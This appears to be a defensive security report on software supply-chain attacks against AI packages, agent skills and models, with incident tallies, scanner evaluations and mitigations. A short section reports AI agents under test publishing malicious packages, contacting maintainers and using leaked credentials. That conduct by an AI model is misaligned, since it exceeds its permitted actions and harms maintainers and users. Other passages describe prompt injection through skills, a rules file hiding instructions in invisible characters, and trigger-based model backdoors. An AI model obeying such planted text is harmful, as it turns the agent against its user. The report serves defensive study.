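On 23 September an attacker published malicious versions of two packages from MemTensor, which makes memory systems for AI agents. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, explains that the attacker had altered MemTensor's build workflows to capture its npm and PyPI tokens just before a release. The malware could spread like a worm, with commands for publishing to both registries, but Aikido found no sign that it had spread further. On npm, clean versions appeared between the infected ones, so whether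 users received the malware depended on when they updated.

According to SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer*, the compromised npm versions came from an account that had published MemTensor's genuine releases, but they lacked the usual reference to a source commit. The security vendor Socket took this as a sign that someone had hijacked the account. SC Media adds that the npm package, a plugin for OpenClaw, also exposed users' prompts to the attacker, including any passwords or keys typed into them.

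Tensorlake runs AI agents and the code they write in isolated cloud environments. Its customers use the service by installing an npm package that averages about 12,000 downloads a week. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that researchers identified a malicious version of the package on 8 October, about 11 minutes after its publication. That version was soon removed from npm. It is less clear how the attacker got in, though Socket saw similarities to an earlier campaign that relied on stolen publishing credentials.

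Tensorlake's sandbox gave no protection because the malware ran outside it, during installation. A programmer installs the Tensorlake package on her own laptop or a build server before using it to send an agent's code to the sandbox. The malicious version included a script that npm ran during installation, with her permissions and access to her keys. The sandbox is designed to contain the agent's code, and nothing in the attack suggests that it failed to do so. To contain the installation as well, she would need to install the package in a second isolated environment without her credentials.

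The Tensorlake malware also made it dangerous to revoke stolen credentials at once, which is the standard advice after a theft. It could monitor a stolen GitHub token and, under certain conditions, delete the user's files if the token stopped working. Mishcon de Reya therefore advises victims to isolate the machine and remove the malware first, then revoke the tokens from a clean machine.

### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, 29 October

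Programmers can use Anthropic's agent Claude Code inside an editor by installing an extension. Cursor's marketplace offered a malicious version of this extension for about 11 hours on 29 October. Thoughtworks estimates that it may have affected up to 5,000 users.

OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that the malicious version, 2.1.313, differed from the normal one in a single file, where someone had inserted 66 lines ahead of the genuine code. When the extension started, these lines collected information about the machine, added the attacker's key to the user's SSH configuration, and tried to open a connection through which the attacker could log in. The rest of the extension was intact, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. Uninstalling the extension may not remove the attacker's key and startup entries.

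OpenSourceMalware couldn't tell whether the attacker had taken over the publisher's account or used another route. Early accounts disagree about where the release appeared. OpenSourceMalware attributed its copy to Open VSX, a public registry of editor extensions, and called the official extension compromised. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, writes that the attacker published it to Cursor's marketplace. The location affects who was at risk, because people who use other editors also install extensions from Open VSX. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) compares the first claims about where the release was distributed with registry records.

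### Microsoft's agent-framework, 17 November

Microsoft's agent-framework is a Python package for building AI agents. On 17 November an attacker published version 1.26.1 on PyPI with a program that stole credentials whenever Python started, even if the framework wasn't used. PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded version 1.26.2, which stayed up for about eight minutes. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* credits StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket with catching the two versions.

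The second upload shows that quarantining a release doesn't end an attack. PyPI had removed the harmful version, but the attacker could still publish as Microsoft. None of the security firms' reports explains how the attacker gained that ability.

Both versions searched for stored keys and asked cloud services for new access tokens. Version 1.26.2 also requested the signed identity statements that GitHub's build service issues. Trusted Publishing relies on such statements, so in principle an attacker could use a stolen one to publish another project's package until it expired. StepSecurity cautions that nobody has confirmed that any of these requests succeeded. A company that replaces its stored passwords after such an attack may also have to cancel tokens that its build system issued while the malware was running.

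### Estimating downloads, and why they aren't thefts

TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* gives the package's average as about 6,900 downloads a day, or 287 an hour. Multiplying this by the time each version was available gives a rough estimate of its downloads:

- Version 1.26.1: 287 × 31/60 ≈ 148
- Version 1.26.2: 287 × 8/60 ≈ 38
- Both together: 287 × 39/60 ≈ 187

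TechRadar's figure of around 150 seems to cover only the first version. OX Security's count of 192,534 downloads a month gives a slightly lower rate of about 267 an hour, for a total of 174 downloads. Either way, the total is in the low hundreds. TechRadar's statement that hundreds of thousands of developers rely on the package daily doesn't fit its own figure of 6,900 downloads a day.

The same calculation is possible for three of the other releases.

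| Release | Average downloads an hour | Time available | Estimated downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 132,000 | 40 minutes | 88,000 |
| Tensorlake, October | 71 | 11 minutes until detection | 13 |
| LiteLLM, October | 137,000 | 1 hour 44 minutes | 237,000 |
| agent-framework, November | 287 | 39 minutes | 187 |

For the October attack on LiteLLM, the security firm Wiz reported about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version, according to The Vanguard USA. That is only about a fifth of what this method estimates, probably because the average includes downloads of every version. Many projects specify an older version, so they kept downloading that one while the malicious release was the newest. If the same proportion applied to agent-framework, the total would be about 40 instead of 187. It might not apply, because users of a newer package may specify a version less often. The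 hourly average also doesn't account for the time of day, and a release during American working hours will probably get more downloads than one at night.

Even an exact download count would not give the number of thefts. Some downloads are automated, as with models and skills, and some users install a package in a container that holds no secrets or behind a firewall that stops the stolen data from leaving. Both make the number of thefts lower than the number of downloads. But a company may also download a package once, store it in an internal registry or build it into a container image, and run it on hundreds of machines, which PyPI would count as one download.

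For agent-framework, the estimate of 187 downloads suggests that the attack was small compared with those on LiteLLM, but it can't show whether anyone lost credentials. The number of people harmed could be zero, or it could exceed the number of downloads if one of the affected machines was a shared build server.

### AI agents as the source of an attack

AI agents have also acted as the attackers. According to disclosures by Anthropic in July 2026 and the UK AI Security Institute in August, agents being tested published malicious packages or approached the maintainers of software projects. Agents can exploit the same weaknesses as human attackers, since a leaked key works for anyone who finds it. Tech Trenches points out that the October attack on LiteLLM began with a key in a public repository and needed no AI, and that Google's Gemini also used credentials from public repositories to get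 into two companies.

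## How often each kind of compromise has been recorded

Nobody can tell a company how likely each kind of attack is to hit it, though knowing this would help the company decide where to spend its security budget. Security firms and researchers publish many numbers, but these measure several different things, and none of them measures that probability.

### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

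| Quantity | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Documented incidents | The two hijackings of LiteLLM in 2026 | Attacks that nobody noticed or reported |
| Malicious components found | The 824 skills Koi had found on ClawHub by mid-February 2026 | Whether anyone installed them |
| Share of a registry | 11.9% of ClawHub's skills in Koi's first audit | Which skills people choose |
| Downloads | 1.7 million installs of the Paperclip clones | Who or what was downloading, and whether the harmful part ran |
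| Confirmed victims | 2,488 corporate domains in data stolen through LiteLLM in March | How many companies were at risk, and how badly each was hurt |

To estimate the probability of a compromise, you need the number of organisations compromised over some period and the number that could have been. If researchers followed 1,000 randomly chosen companies for a year and 30 were compromised through an AI component, 3% would be a fair estimate of a similar company's risk over a year. None of the figures in the table has this form. The victim count comes closest, but nobody has published how many companies were running LiteLLM at the time.

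A registry share is the easiest figure to misuse because it looks most like a probability. Programmers don't pick skills at random, so their risk also depends on how they choose. If a programmer did pick ten at random from a registry where 11.9% were malicious, her chance of getting at least one malicious skill would be 1 − 0.881¹⁰, or about 72%. At 0.16%, the share in Liu and colleagues' study of two other registries, it would be about 1.6%. Her risk would be much lower if she used only publishers she knew, and higher if she looked for cryptocurrency tools, which the ClawHavoc attackers often imitated.

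The share of malicious skills also falls when a registry grows. ClawHub had 48,682 skills by March. If all 824 malicious skills Koi had found by mid-February had stayed up and nobody had added more, their share would have dropped from 7.7% to 1.7% within weeks, with no improvement in security.

A publisher can also inflate download counts, as someone almost certainly did for the fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face. MITRE records an exercise in which a researcher published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" and ran a script to raise its download count, to make it easier to find and look more trustworthy. The skill only contacted his server and warned the user.

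### The ATLAS case studies

ATLAS is the obvious source for a count of all six sub-techniques. Its July 2026 data file contains 68 case studies. Here, a case counts once for a sub-technique if MITRE links at least one step of the case to that sub-technique.

The table covers the first 61 cases, CS0000 to CS0060. The other seven are all exercises, so including them wouldn't change the count of real incidents. At least two of them, on poisoned chat templates and abandoned Hugging Face account names, are supply chain attacks on models, so the exercise figures are minimums. A case is "real" if, judging by the steps MITRE describes, somebody acted outside a research exercise.

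| Sub-technique | Real | Exercises | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0 | 0 | |
| AI Software | 2 | 3 | Real: PyTorch, Amazon Q. Exercises: a malicious notebook, an invented package name, a poisoned rules file |
| Data | 2 | 0 | Tay, VirusTotal |
| Model | 1 | 3 | Real: ShadowRay. Exercises: PoisonGPT, a fake company account on Hugging Face, altered phone apps |
| Container Registry | 0 | 1 | Trend Micro's study |
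| AI Agent Tool | 1 | 2 | Real: postmark-mcp. Exercises: Invariant's SSH key experiment, "What Would Elon Do?" |
| Parent technique only | 1 | 0 | The two pickle models that ReversingLabs found |

Of the sixteen cases, seven are real and nine are exercises, but not every real case includes a confirmed supply chain compromise. In ShadowRay, attackers broke into exposed clusters running Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines. Researchers found cryptocurrency miners and stored keys on the clusters, including some keys for Hugging Face. MITRE links the case to the Model sub-technique because those keys "could allow" an attacker to replace the victims' models.

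Without ShadowRay, Model has no real incidents left, although MITRE labels it Realized. The two pickle models would most naturally support that label, but MITRE links them only to the general technique, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like tests. The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 would be stronger support, but it isn't among the sixteen.

The Amazon Q case shows that a real attack can have no known victim. One step in MITRE's record describes the agent deleting files and cloud resources, but AWS reported that a syntax error made the command fail.

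The exercises also vary in how much of a supply chain attack the researchers carried out. In the poisoned rules file, they hid instructions to a coding assistant in invisible characters, so a person reviewing the file would have seen only harmless text. MITRE notes that they could then have shared the file on public sites, but doesn't report that they did. In the phone app case, researchers took models out of Android apps and added a small network that recognises a trigger and overrides the model's answer. The altered app would still have needed a separate supply chain compromise to reach anyone's phone.

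### How cases get into ATLAS

The number of cases in the catalogue more than doubled between September 2025 and July 2026. The catalogue depends on what contributors choose to submit, and MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026) describes new workflows that make submitting a case easier. These workflows may account for part of any rise in supply chain cases next year.

The catalogue omits many of the attacks described in earlier sections. Between December 2022 and November 2026, attackers got malicious code into AI packages or coding tools at least eleven times: PyTorch's nightly builds, Ultralytics, Amazon Q, Cline, LiteLLM (twice), mistralai, MemTensor, Tensorlake, the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace and Microsoft's agent-framework. Six of these came before the July 2026 release, but only PyTorch and Amazon Q are among the sixteen cases. ClawHavoc, which involved hundreds of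 malicious skills, is also missing.

Trends in the catalogue can be the opposite of trends in real attacks. Supply chain cases made up 11 of the first 33 cases but only 5 of the next 28, assuming MITRE numbered its cases in the order it added them. Over roughly the same period, real supply chain attacks on AI tools became more frequent. The share probably fell because researchers were submitting many prompt injection cases.

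ATLAS is therefore good evidence that a kind of attack exists, and its step-by-step records help with planning a defence, but it can't be used to rank the six sub-techniques by frequency.

### Large totals for packages, models and MCP servers

Security vendors publish far larger numbers. JFrog's 2026 report gives about 177,000 malicious packages (a total of 171,592 is also in circulation), 969 malicious skills and 495 malicious models. The roughly 180-fold gap between packages and skills doesn't measure their relative danger, because the package registries are older and hold millions of packages, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

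One campaign can also dominate a total like this. In November 2025 Amazon's security researchers reported more than 150,000 npm packages published to collect cryptocurrency rewards. They cluttered the registry but mostly didn't steal anything from the people who installed them. A vendor's total could change severalfold depending on whether the vendor counts such packages as malicious.

Protect AI, a security vendor that scans uploads to Hugging Face, has run the largest model scan for which the total number scanned was published. By April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each model has one repository, about 3.7% of models had a reported issue. The number of models with issues is about 500 times the number of malicious models JFrog had reported a year earlier.

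Both figures can be right, because "suspicious" also covers the many legitimate pickle files that scanners flag. Protect AI's 3.7% is therefore a poor measure of the share of models that contain malicious code, though it is a reasonable measure of the share worth checking before loading.

Surveys of MCP servers need the same caution. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (2025), Hasan and colleagues scanned 1,899 open-source servers and found ordinary security flaws in 7.2% of them. They also reported tool poisoning in 5.5%, or about 104 servers, but that figure depends on an automated scanner that looks for suspicious text in tool descriptions. Such a scanner can flag an honest developer's "always call this tool first" and would miss a malicious server like postmark-mcp, whose descriptions contained nothing unusual. Surveys of missing logins measure exposure and don't establish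 that anyone has tampered with a server. To estimate reliably what share of MCP servers are malicious, researchers would have to run the suspicious ones, as Liu and colleagues did with skills.

### Why the skill totals disagree

In February 2026, several firms counted malicious skills on ClawHub, and their totals differed widely. The blockchain security firm SlowMist reported 472, and the Chinese antivirus company Antiy reported 1,184. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security vendor Snyk confirmed 76 in a collection that also included skills.sh.

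| Source | Count | Out of | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 341 | 2,857 | Malicious skills listed at the time |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 76 | 3,984 | Malicious payloads that a person had confirmed |
| SlowMist | 472 | | Malicious skills |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | 10,700 | Malicious skills, after rapid growth of the registry |
| Antiy | 1,184 | | Malicious skills that had ever appeared, including deleted ones |

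Much of the difference between the totals comes from when each firm counted and whether it included deleted skills. ClawHub was removing skills while attackers uploaded more, so two audits a week apart could differ by hundreds. Antiy's total is the highest partly because it includes skills that were no longer available. Adding the rows together would be wrong because most of the firms probably examined many of the same ClawHavoc skills.

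The rest of the disagreement is about definitions, which can change the figures greatly. Of the 3,984 skills in the Snyk study, 1,467 (36.8%) had at least one security flaw, 534 (13.4%) had a critical one and 76 (1.9%) contained a confirmed malicious payload. The first figure could easily be mistaken for the share of skills that are malicious.

### Honest mistakes in 48,682 skills

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined every skill in a March 2026 copy of ClawHub for *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, the most careful study of flawed skills. They excluded malware, assuming that the skill's author is honest and that the attacker controls only something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email.

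One of their examples is a business travel skill with a script that inserts details such as the destination city into a command without checking them. An attacker could send a travel-approval email in which the "city" is really a command. If the agent passes that field to the script, the computer runs the attacker's command with the user's permissions.

Li and colleagues ran automated tools over all 48,682 skills, looking for code that passes an agent's input to a command or evaluates it as a program. The tools flagged 848 skills. One researcher read every flagged case and confirmed an exploitable path in 315 (37% of those flagged and 0.65% of the registry). Most of the rest were false alarms. In others, the dangerous input came from a setting that only the machine's operator could change, or the code never ran.

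A second researcher independently labelled all 848. The two researchers' agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.645 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They disagreed mainly over whether the agent or the operator sets certain values. The count of 315 is probably too low, because the tools covered only Python and JavaScript and at first missed two JavaScript file types. Adding those file types produced 32 more confirmed skills.

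The study also shows that unreviewed alerts can greatly overstate how many skills are risky. Searches for risky installation commands matched 3,440 SKILL.md files, but manual checks suggested that only about 910 contained such a command. One search pattern, meant to catch instructions that expose a secret, produced 2,232 of the matches, mostly from security warnings and placeholder text. Of 433 skills that seemed to print passwords or keys where the agent would read them, 22 did, though a sample of the weaker alerts suggested about 125 more.

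Copying also inflates counts. The team found 1,350 cases where an author had specified an exact Python package version that had a known flaw. One file accounted for 1,092 of them because a single author had copied it into 40 skills.

### Why an agent seldom reached the flaws

A dependency scanner would have raised far more alarms than the 315. The team found 1,555 skills that depended on a package version with a known flaw, about half of the skills whose dependency versions they could determine. In 78% of the 1,555, at least one flaw was already public when the author published the skill. An attacker's input could reach the flawed function in only 47, or 3.0%.

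A flaw in a dependency matters here only if the skill loads the package, calls the function that contains the flaw, and passes it input that came from the agent. About three quarters of the 21,012 combinations of skill and flaw failed the first condition, because skill developers had listed packages that their skills never loaded or needed only for development and testing. Many other flaws let an attacker crash a server, so they are of little use against skills that don't run one.

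Flaws in the skills' own code were much easier to exploit than flaws in their dependencies once the attacker's input arrived. The team reproduced 40 flagged cases in a sandbox, using harmless commands and fake credentials. The attack worked on 21 of 22 flaws in the skills' own code and on none of the 14 in dependencies. The team chose some of these cases to cover different kinds of flaw, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact rates.

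They then tested 200 randomly chosen skills with a working agent, built on GPT-4o mini, that read the attacker's text as part of a task. The code scanner had flagged all 200, but manual review had confirmed a flaw in only 70. The planted command ran with 97 of the 200 skills (48.5%).

In 95 of those 97 successes, the agent put the attacker's text into its own command line, and the shell (the program that interprets commands) ran it before the skill started. To separate this cause from flaws in the skill, the team gave the agent a different tool, which starts a program directly and passes it the input as plain text. With that tool, the attack reached a flaw in the skill in 10 of the 200, or 5.0%.

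The 5.0% rate is out of all 200 skills, including 130 without a confirmed flaw. All ten successes were among the 70 skills with a confirmed flaw, a rate of 14%. Another 13 of the 70 failed only because a package was missing from the test machine. If all 13 had succeeded with the required packages installed, the rate would have been 33%.

Agents therefore seem to reach flaws in a skill's dependencies only rarely. For flaws in the skill's own code, the result depends heavily on the agent. In a smaller trial, the model often rewrote a suspicious city name into something harmless but passed on web addresses and dates unchanged. GPT-4o refused text that was recognisably code. Both models are old by late 2026, and the rates for current agents could be quite different.

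For someone deciding which skills to fix first, the 315 matter more than the 1,555. In total, Li and colleagues confirmed problems, including printed passwords and keys, in 381 skills. Six months later, 83% of these were still listed, and the group had about 529,000 downloads. Each download is a possible opportunity for an attacker, but automated copying inflates the count, and Li and colleagues don't claim that anyone had used these opportunities.

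### The best count for each sub-technique

Only two of the six sub-techniques, those for models and agent tools, have a count with a usable denominator. The count for models is a number of warnings. The count for agent tools is a number of skills whose behaviour researchers observed, and it doesn't cover MCP servers.

| Sub-technique | Best count | Denominator | Source's interest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
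| Hardware | No case in ATLAS | | MITRE is a non-profit but relies on submissions | Very low, because victims might not notice |
| AI Software | 11 attacks on AI packages and coding tools, 2022 to 2026 | | Mostly the affected projects and security vendors | High that they happened; the full number is unknown |
| Data | 2 real cases in ATLAS | | MITRE is a non-profit but relies on submissions | Low, since one of the two hardly fits |
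| Model | 51,700 models with unsafe or suspicious issues | 1.41 million repositories | Protect AI sells model scanning | Low as a count of malicious models |
| Container Registry | 1 malicious image of an AI tool (LiteLLM, October 2026) | | LiteLLM was the victim | High for this case; others may be missing |
| AI Agent Tool | 157 malicious skills | 98,380 skills in two registries | A research paper that needed striking results less than a vendor would | High that these were malicious; the true number is larger |

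## Posture assessment: what can be learned before a component runs

A company has to inspect its own machines to find out whether they contain a malicious component, because counts of attacks on others don't show this. When LiteLLM's maintainers announced in October 2026 that version 1.107.0 was malicious, companies with an up-to-date list of their software could find the affected machines in minutes. The rest had to search their laptops, build servers and container images while the malware might still be running, and could easily miss a copy that an agent framework had installed as a dependency.

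Refusing a component before installation also avoids having to clean up after it and replace stolen keys. A registry can check a component once for everyone who might download it.

### Inventories

A company keeps an inventory to look up which components it has and where they are. For ordinary software, this is usually a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable file that lists a program's packages, versions and suppliers. One tool builds the list from lock files, package folders and the layers of container images. Another compares each entry with public records of malware and known flaws, and checks again as new records appear.

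An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the usual list of software components. For the coding assistant, it would list the exact commit of the Qwen model, the version of The Stack and, ideally, every MCP server and skill. CycloneDX, a common format for these lists, has had fields for models and datasets since 2023, but the Australian Signals Directorate still described AI bills of materials as "emerging" in October 2025.

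Inventories go out of date quickly when agents install software. The security firm Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). Bloom's data comes from a few dozen organisations, which may be unusually heavy users of agents. But even at a tenth of that rate, a quarterly inventory of a developer's machine would be missing about 100 packages by the end of the quarter.

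A complete inventory also doesn't help until somebody has identified the malicious component. On 9 September 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of dforge-mcp, an MCP server on npm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that when the security firm CloudSEK published its analysis 11 days later, neither the maintainer nor two of the main public databases had issued a warning. A company that had installed the malicious version would have seen it in its inventory, with nothing to mark it as dangerous.

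### Digests and signatures

A company uses a file's hash, or digest, to check that the file is identical to one it recorded earlier, and a signature to check who released it. The publisher signs the hash with a private key. The user then hashes the received file and checks the result against the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if somebody has changed even one weight or signed with a different key. A model's publisher can sign a list of the hashes of every file in the folder, so that the signature also covers the configuration files and the chat template.

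A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the file is safe, because a publisher can unknowingly sign malware, as happened in LiteLLM's pipeline in October 2026. The user also has to know whose signature to expect. Mithril Security could have validly signed its altered model as "EleuterAI", and users could have overlooked the missing "h" just as easily.

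If a build is reproducible, anyone can repeat it from the public source and compare digests. This comparison would have exposed the first malicious Ultralytics release, because the malicious code wasn't in the public source. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends reproducible builds for models too, but they are rarely practical for large ones. The user would have to repeat the training, which can cost millions of dollars, and small differences in the order of calculations would still produce slightly different weights.

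### Provenance records and the npm flaw

Provenance records are signed build records that identify the repository, commit and workflow behind a release. They helped investigators trace the Ultralytics attack. GitHub, which owns npm, says people watch for packages that suddenly stop using Trusted Publishing, because an attacker with a stolen key may have published the new version.

In 2026 Bloom found a flaw in npm's version of Trusted Publishing that let an attacker publish someone else's package without stealing anything. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository may publish a package, and npm recorded that repository by name. If a maintainer registered ana/parser and later renamed her account, a stranger could register the freed name "ana", create a repository called "parser" with a matching workflow file, and receive a credential to publish her package. The token GitHub sends to npm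 also includes permanent ID numbers for the repository and its owner, but npm didn't check them.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month, and tested the attack on a package of its own. The resulting release had a valid provenance record that named the attacker's repository. Because that repository had the maintainer's old name, a user who compared the record with earlier ones might well have noticed no difference.

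GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. The first successful release now ties a package to the repository's permanent identity, and an unused configuration expires after 48 hours. Help Net Security notes that GitHub didn't say in its statement whether the fix protects configurations used to publish before the change. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

Attackers have less need for such flaws because they can take over a maintainer's account and use the genuine repository. The dforge-mcp attacker did this, and the malicious release had a valid provenance record. As CloudSEK put it, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest". On 4 August an attacker took over the account behind keyv, a widely used JavaScript library. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* reports that the malicious versions had valid provenance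 and that the worm in them reached more than 1,280 packages within hours.

Stricter rules about what a record must contain would stop some of these releases. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that in June an attacker used temporary branches (side copies of the code) to publish more than 30 malicious Red Hat packages with valid provenance, leaving the main branch untouched. A rule that accepted only releases from the main branch would probably have blocked them, but it wouldn't have stopped the keyv or dforge-mcp attackers, who changed the main branch itself.

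### Scanning and sandbox testing

Of these checks, only scanning and sandbox testing address whether a component is harmful. Scanning examines the files without running them, using fixed rules, signatures of known malware or a language model that assesses the component's purpose. Sandbox testing runs the component in isolation and records what it does.

A skill does nothing until an agent uses it, so the tester also needs an agent and a plausible request. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) put each skill in a container with a coding agent, asked the agent to do the task the skill advertised, and recorded network connections, file changes and new processes for up to six minutes. Such a test can miss behaviour that appears only after a longer wait or a different request. Neither method can detect a malicious update made after the review, and finding a backdoor in a model's weights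 requires separate detectors.

### How well skill scanners perform

Four papers from 2026 tested scanners for malicious skills. Guo and colleagues compared existing products. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) and *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) each tested a scanner built by the paper's own team. The table gives the share of malicious skills a scanner caught and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flagged.

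| Test | Malicious skills | Harmless skills | Scanner | Caught | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100 real | 100 | MalSkills | 92% | 5% |
| | | | Cisco, with a language model | 96% | 23% |
| Guo and colleagues | 3,944, mostly generated | 4,000 | Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| | | | Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| | | | AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 15.5% |
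| | | | Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| | | | VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 266 written for the test | 2,000 | SkillsMetric | 62% | 5% |
| Ou and colleagues | 157 real | 299 | SkillLite | 74% | 5% |

In Guo and colleagues' test, the scanners that caught most of the malicious skills also flagged many harmless ones. Harmless skills often install programs, run commands and require keys, so a scanner has to determine whether the advertised task justifies these actions. The share of malicious skills a scanner catches is meaningful only alongside the share of harmless skills it flags. For example, Attention Tracker, a prompt injection detector in the same test, caught every malicious skill by flagging all 7,944 skills.

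Results for the same product vary between tests. On Guo and colleagues' collection, Cisco's scanner wrongly flagged 36.6% of the harmless skills when Guo and colleagues ran it and 46% when Ou and colleagues did. Ou and colleagues used a much smaller language model because they wanted to know what a company could run on its own computers. They limited most of the other scanners they compared with SkillLite in the same way, so SkillLite's lead doesn't show that it would beat those scanners if they used larger models.

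VirusTotal's results depend even more on the sample. It caught 87.9% of the 703 real malicious skills in Guo and colleagues' collection, but only 21.6% of the whole collection. Two accounts had published 81% of the real malicious skills, and most used the same trick, a fake required program that delivered malware. VirusTotal recognised 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only three of the 33 that stole credentials directly. ClawHub's reliance on VirusTotal therefore protects users much better against a repeat of ClawHavoc than against other attacks. VirusTotal's very low false alarm rate may also be lower than it would be on unscreened skills, because the harmless skills came from ClawHub and had already passed its screening.

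In tests by Guo and colleagues, Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of the skills that relied on prompt injection, which contradicts their abstract's claim that the strongest detector "collapses" on prompt injection. Other scanners did get worse. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the skills with malicious code but only 74.8% of those that relied on prompt injection.

SkillsMetric uses fixed rules and statistics rather than a language model, so it can process more than 100 skills a second. It caught 26 of 28 skills that sent data out but none of the 11 that destroyed the user's files, because legitimate clean-up scripts use the same commands. Chen and colleagues wrote the malicious test skills themselves, mostly by inserting attacks into real skills, and some categories contain only two or three examples.

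### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good scanner raises mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and for now treat all the other skills as harmless:

- Malicious skills caught: 157 × 0.95 ≈ 149
- Harmless skills flagged: 98,223 × 0.05 ≈ 4,911
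- Total alarms: 149 + 4,911 = 5,060
- Share of alarms that are correct: 149 / 5,060 ≈ 3%

The scanner misses about eight malicious skills and flags 33 harmless skills for every malicious one it catches. Reviewing all 5,060 alarms at ten minutes each would take one person about 21 working weeks.

The same scanner's alarms would have been correct far more often on ClawHub in early February 2026, when Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. It would have caught about 324 of them and wrongly flagged about 126 harmless skills, so 72% of its alarms would have been correct. Liu and colleagues' figure of 157 is an undercount. If the true number were ten times as high, about 24% of the scanner's alarms on their dataset would be correct.

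For half its alarms to be correct with 157 malicious skills, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 0.15% of the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues seem to have come close to that rate when they ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious, though the registries had not yet confirmed them. The other 220 were false alarms, about 0.15% of the collection, compared with 5% in the team's own benchmark.

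The gap may exist because the harmless skills in the benchmark were popular, and popular skills probably do more than the average skill, which gives a scanner more to flag. A false alarm rate from a small benchmark can be a poor guide to the rate in a whole registry. Nobody reviewed the other 149,488 skills, so the field test doesn't show how many malicious ones MalSkills missed.

Rare threats cause more trouble for a registry than for a single company. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a company that wants to install 50 skills can expect two or three false alarms, which somebody can check in an afternoon. At Liu and colleagues' rate of malicious skills, there is about an 8% chance that at least one of the 50 is malicious, which would make the check worthwhile.

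### Admission gates

An admission gate can combine several of these checks. When a programmer requests a package, her company's internal registry might check it against a list of known malware, compare its hash with the lock file, and verify its signature and provenance. If a check fails, the registry doesn't deliver the package. The gate has to cover every route, because if the programmer's machine can still reach PyPI directly, she or her agent can bypass the gate.

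Some gates can be enabled with a single setting. In February 2026 npm gained an option to refuse packages that come straight from a Git repository. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that such packages can run code during installation even if the user has turned off installation scripts. GitHub recommends blocking them but left them allowed by default to avoid breaking existing projects.

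Blocking every component a scanner flags would keep out useful software whenever the scanner raises a false alarm, so the company has to decide which findings justify blocking. Chen and colleagues give each skill a risk score from 0 to 100. They suggest having a language model review skills with intermediate scores and blocking those above a higher cutoff, such as 45. When they scored 138,133 real skills, about 0.3% (around 400) reached 45. But the highest-scoring skills they inspected were mostly legitimate security tools, so blocking at that cutoff might mainly keep out legitimate skills.

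It seems more sensible to block components automatically only on findings that are rarely wrong, such as a mismatched hash or a confirmed malware record, and to hold other flagged components for human review. A second scanner would reduce the number of held components, but by less than its error rate suggests, because both scanners are likely to flag the same security tools.

### A waiting period for new releases

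A gate can also refuse every version younger than a certain age, without examining its contents. The table shows how such a rule would have worked against seven malicious releases.

| Malicious release | Time available | Avoided by waiting one day? | Avoided by waiting seven days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 31 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 1 hour 44 minutes | Yes | Yes |
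| Cline 2.3.0 | About 8 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code extension 2.1.313 | About 11 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | About 12 hours | Yes | Yes |
| torchtriton | About 5 days | No | Yes |
| Paperclip clones | 22 days | No | No |

Waiting before installing new versions works only if somebody withdraws the malicious version during the wait. The malicious dforge-mcp release was the latest version for about 36 minutes. If the maintainer had published a clean version after it but left the malicious one in the registry, a company that waits one day before installing new versions would have been offered the malicious one for about 36 minutes the next day.

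Waiting to install new releases also relies on other people not waiting, or on scanners that check releases immediately. If every user had waited a day, the developer whose machine crashed would have discovered the March attack on LiteLLM a day later. Security firms spotted the October attack within six minutes, so they can partly replace early users as a warning system.

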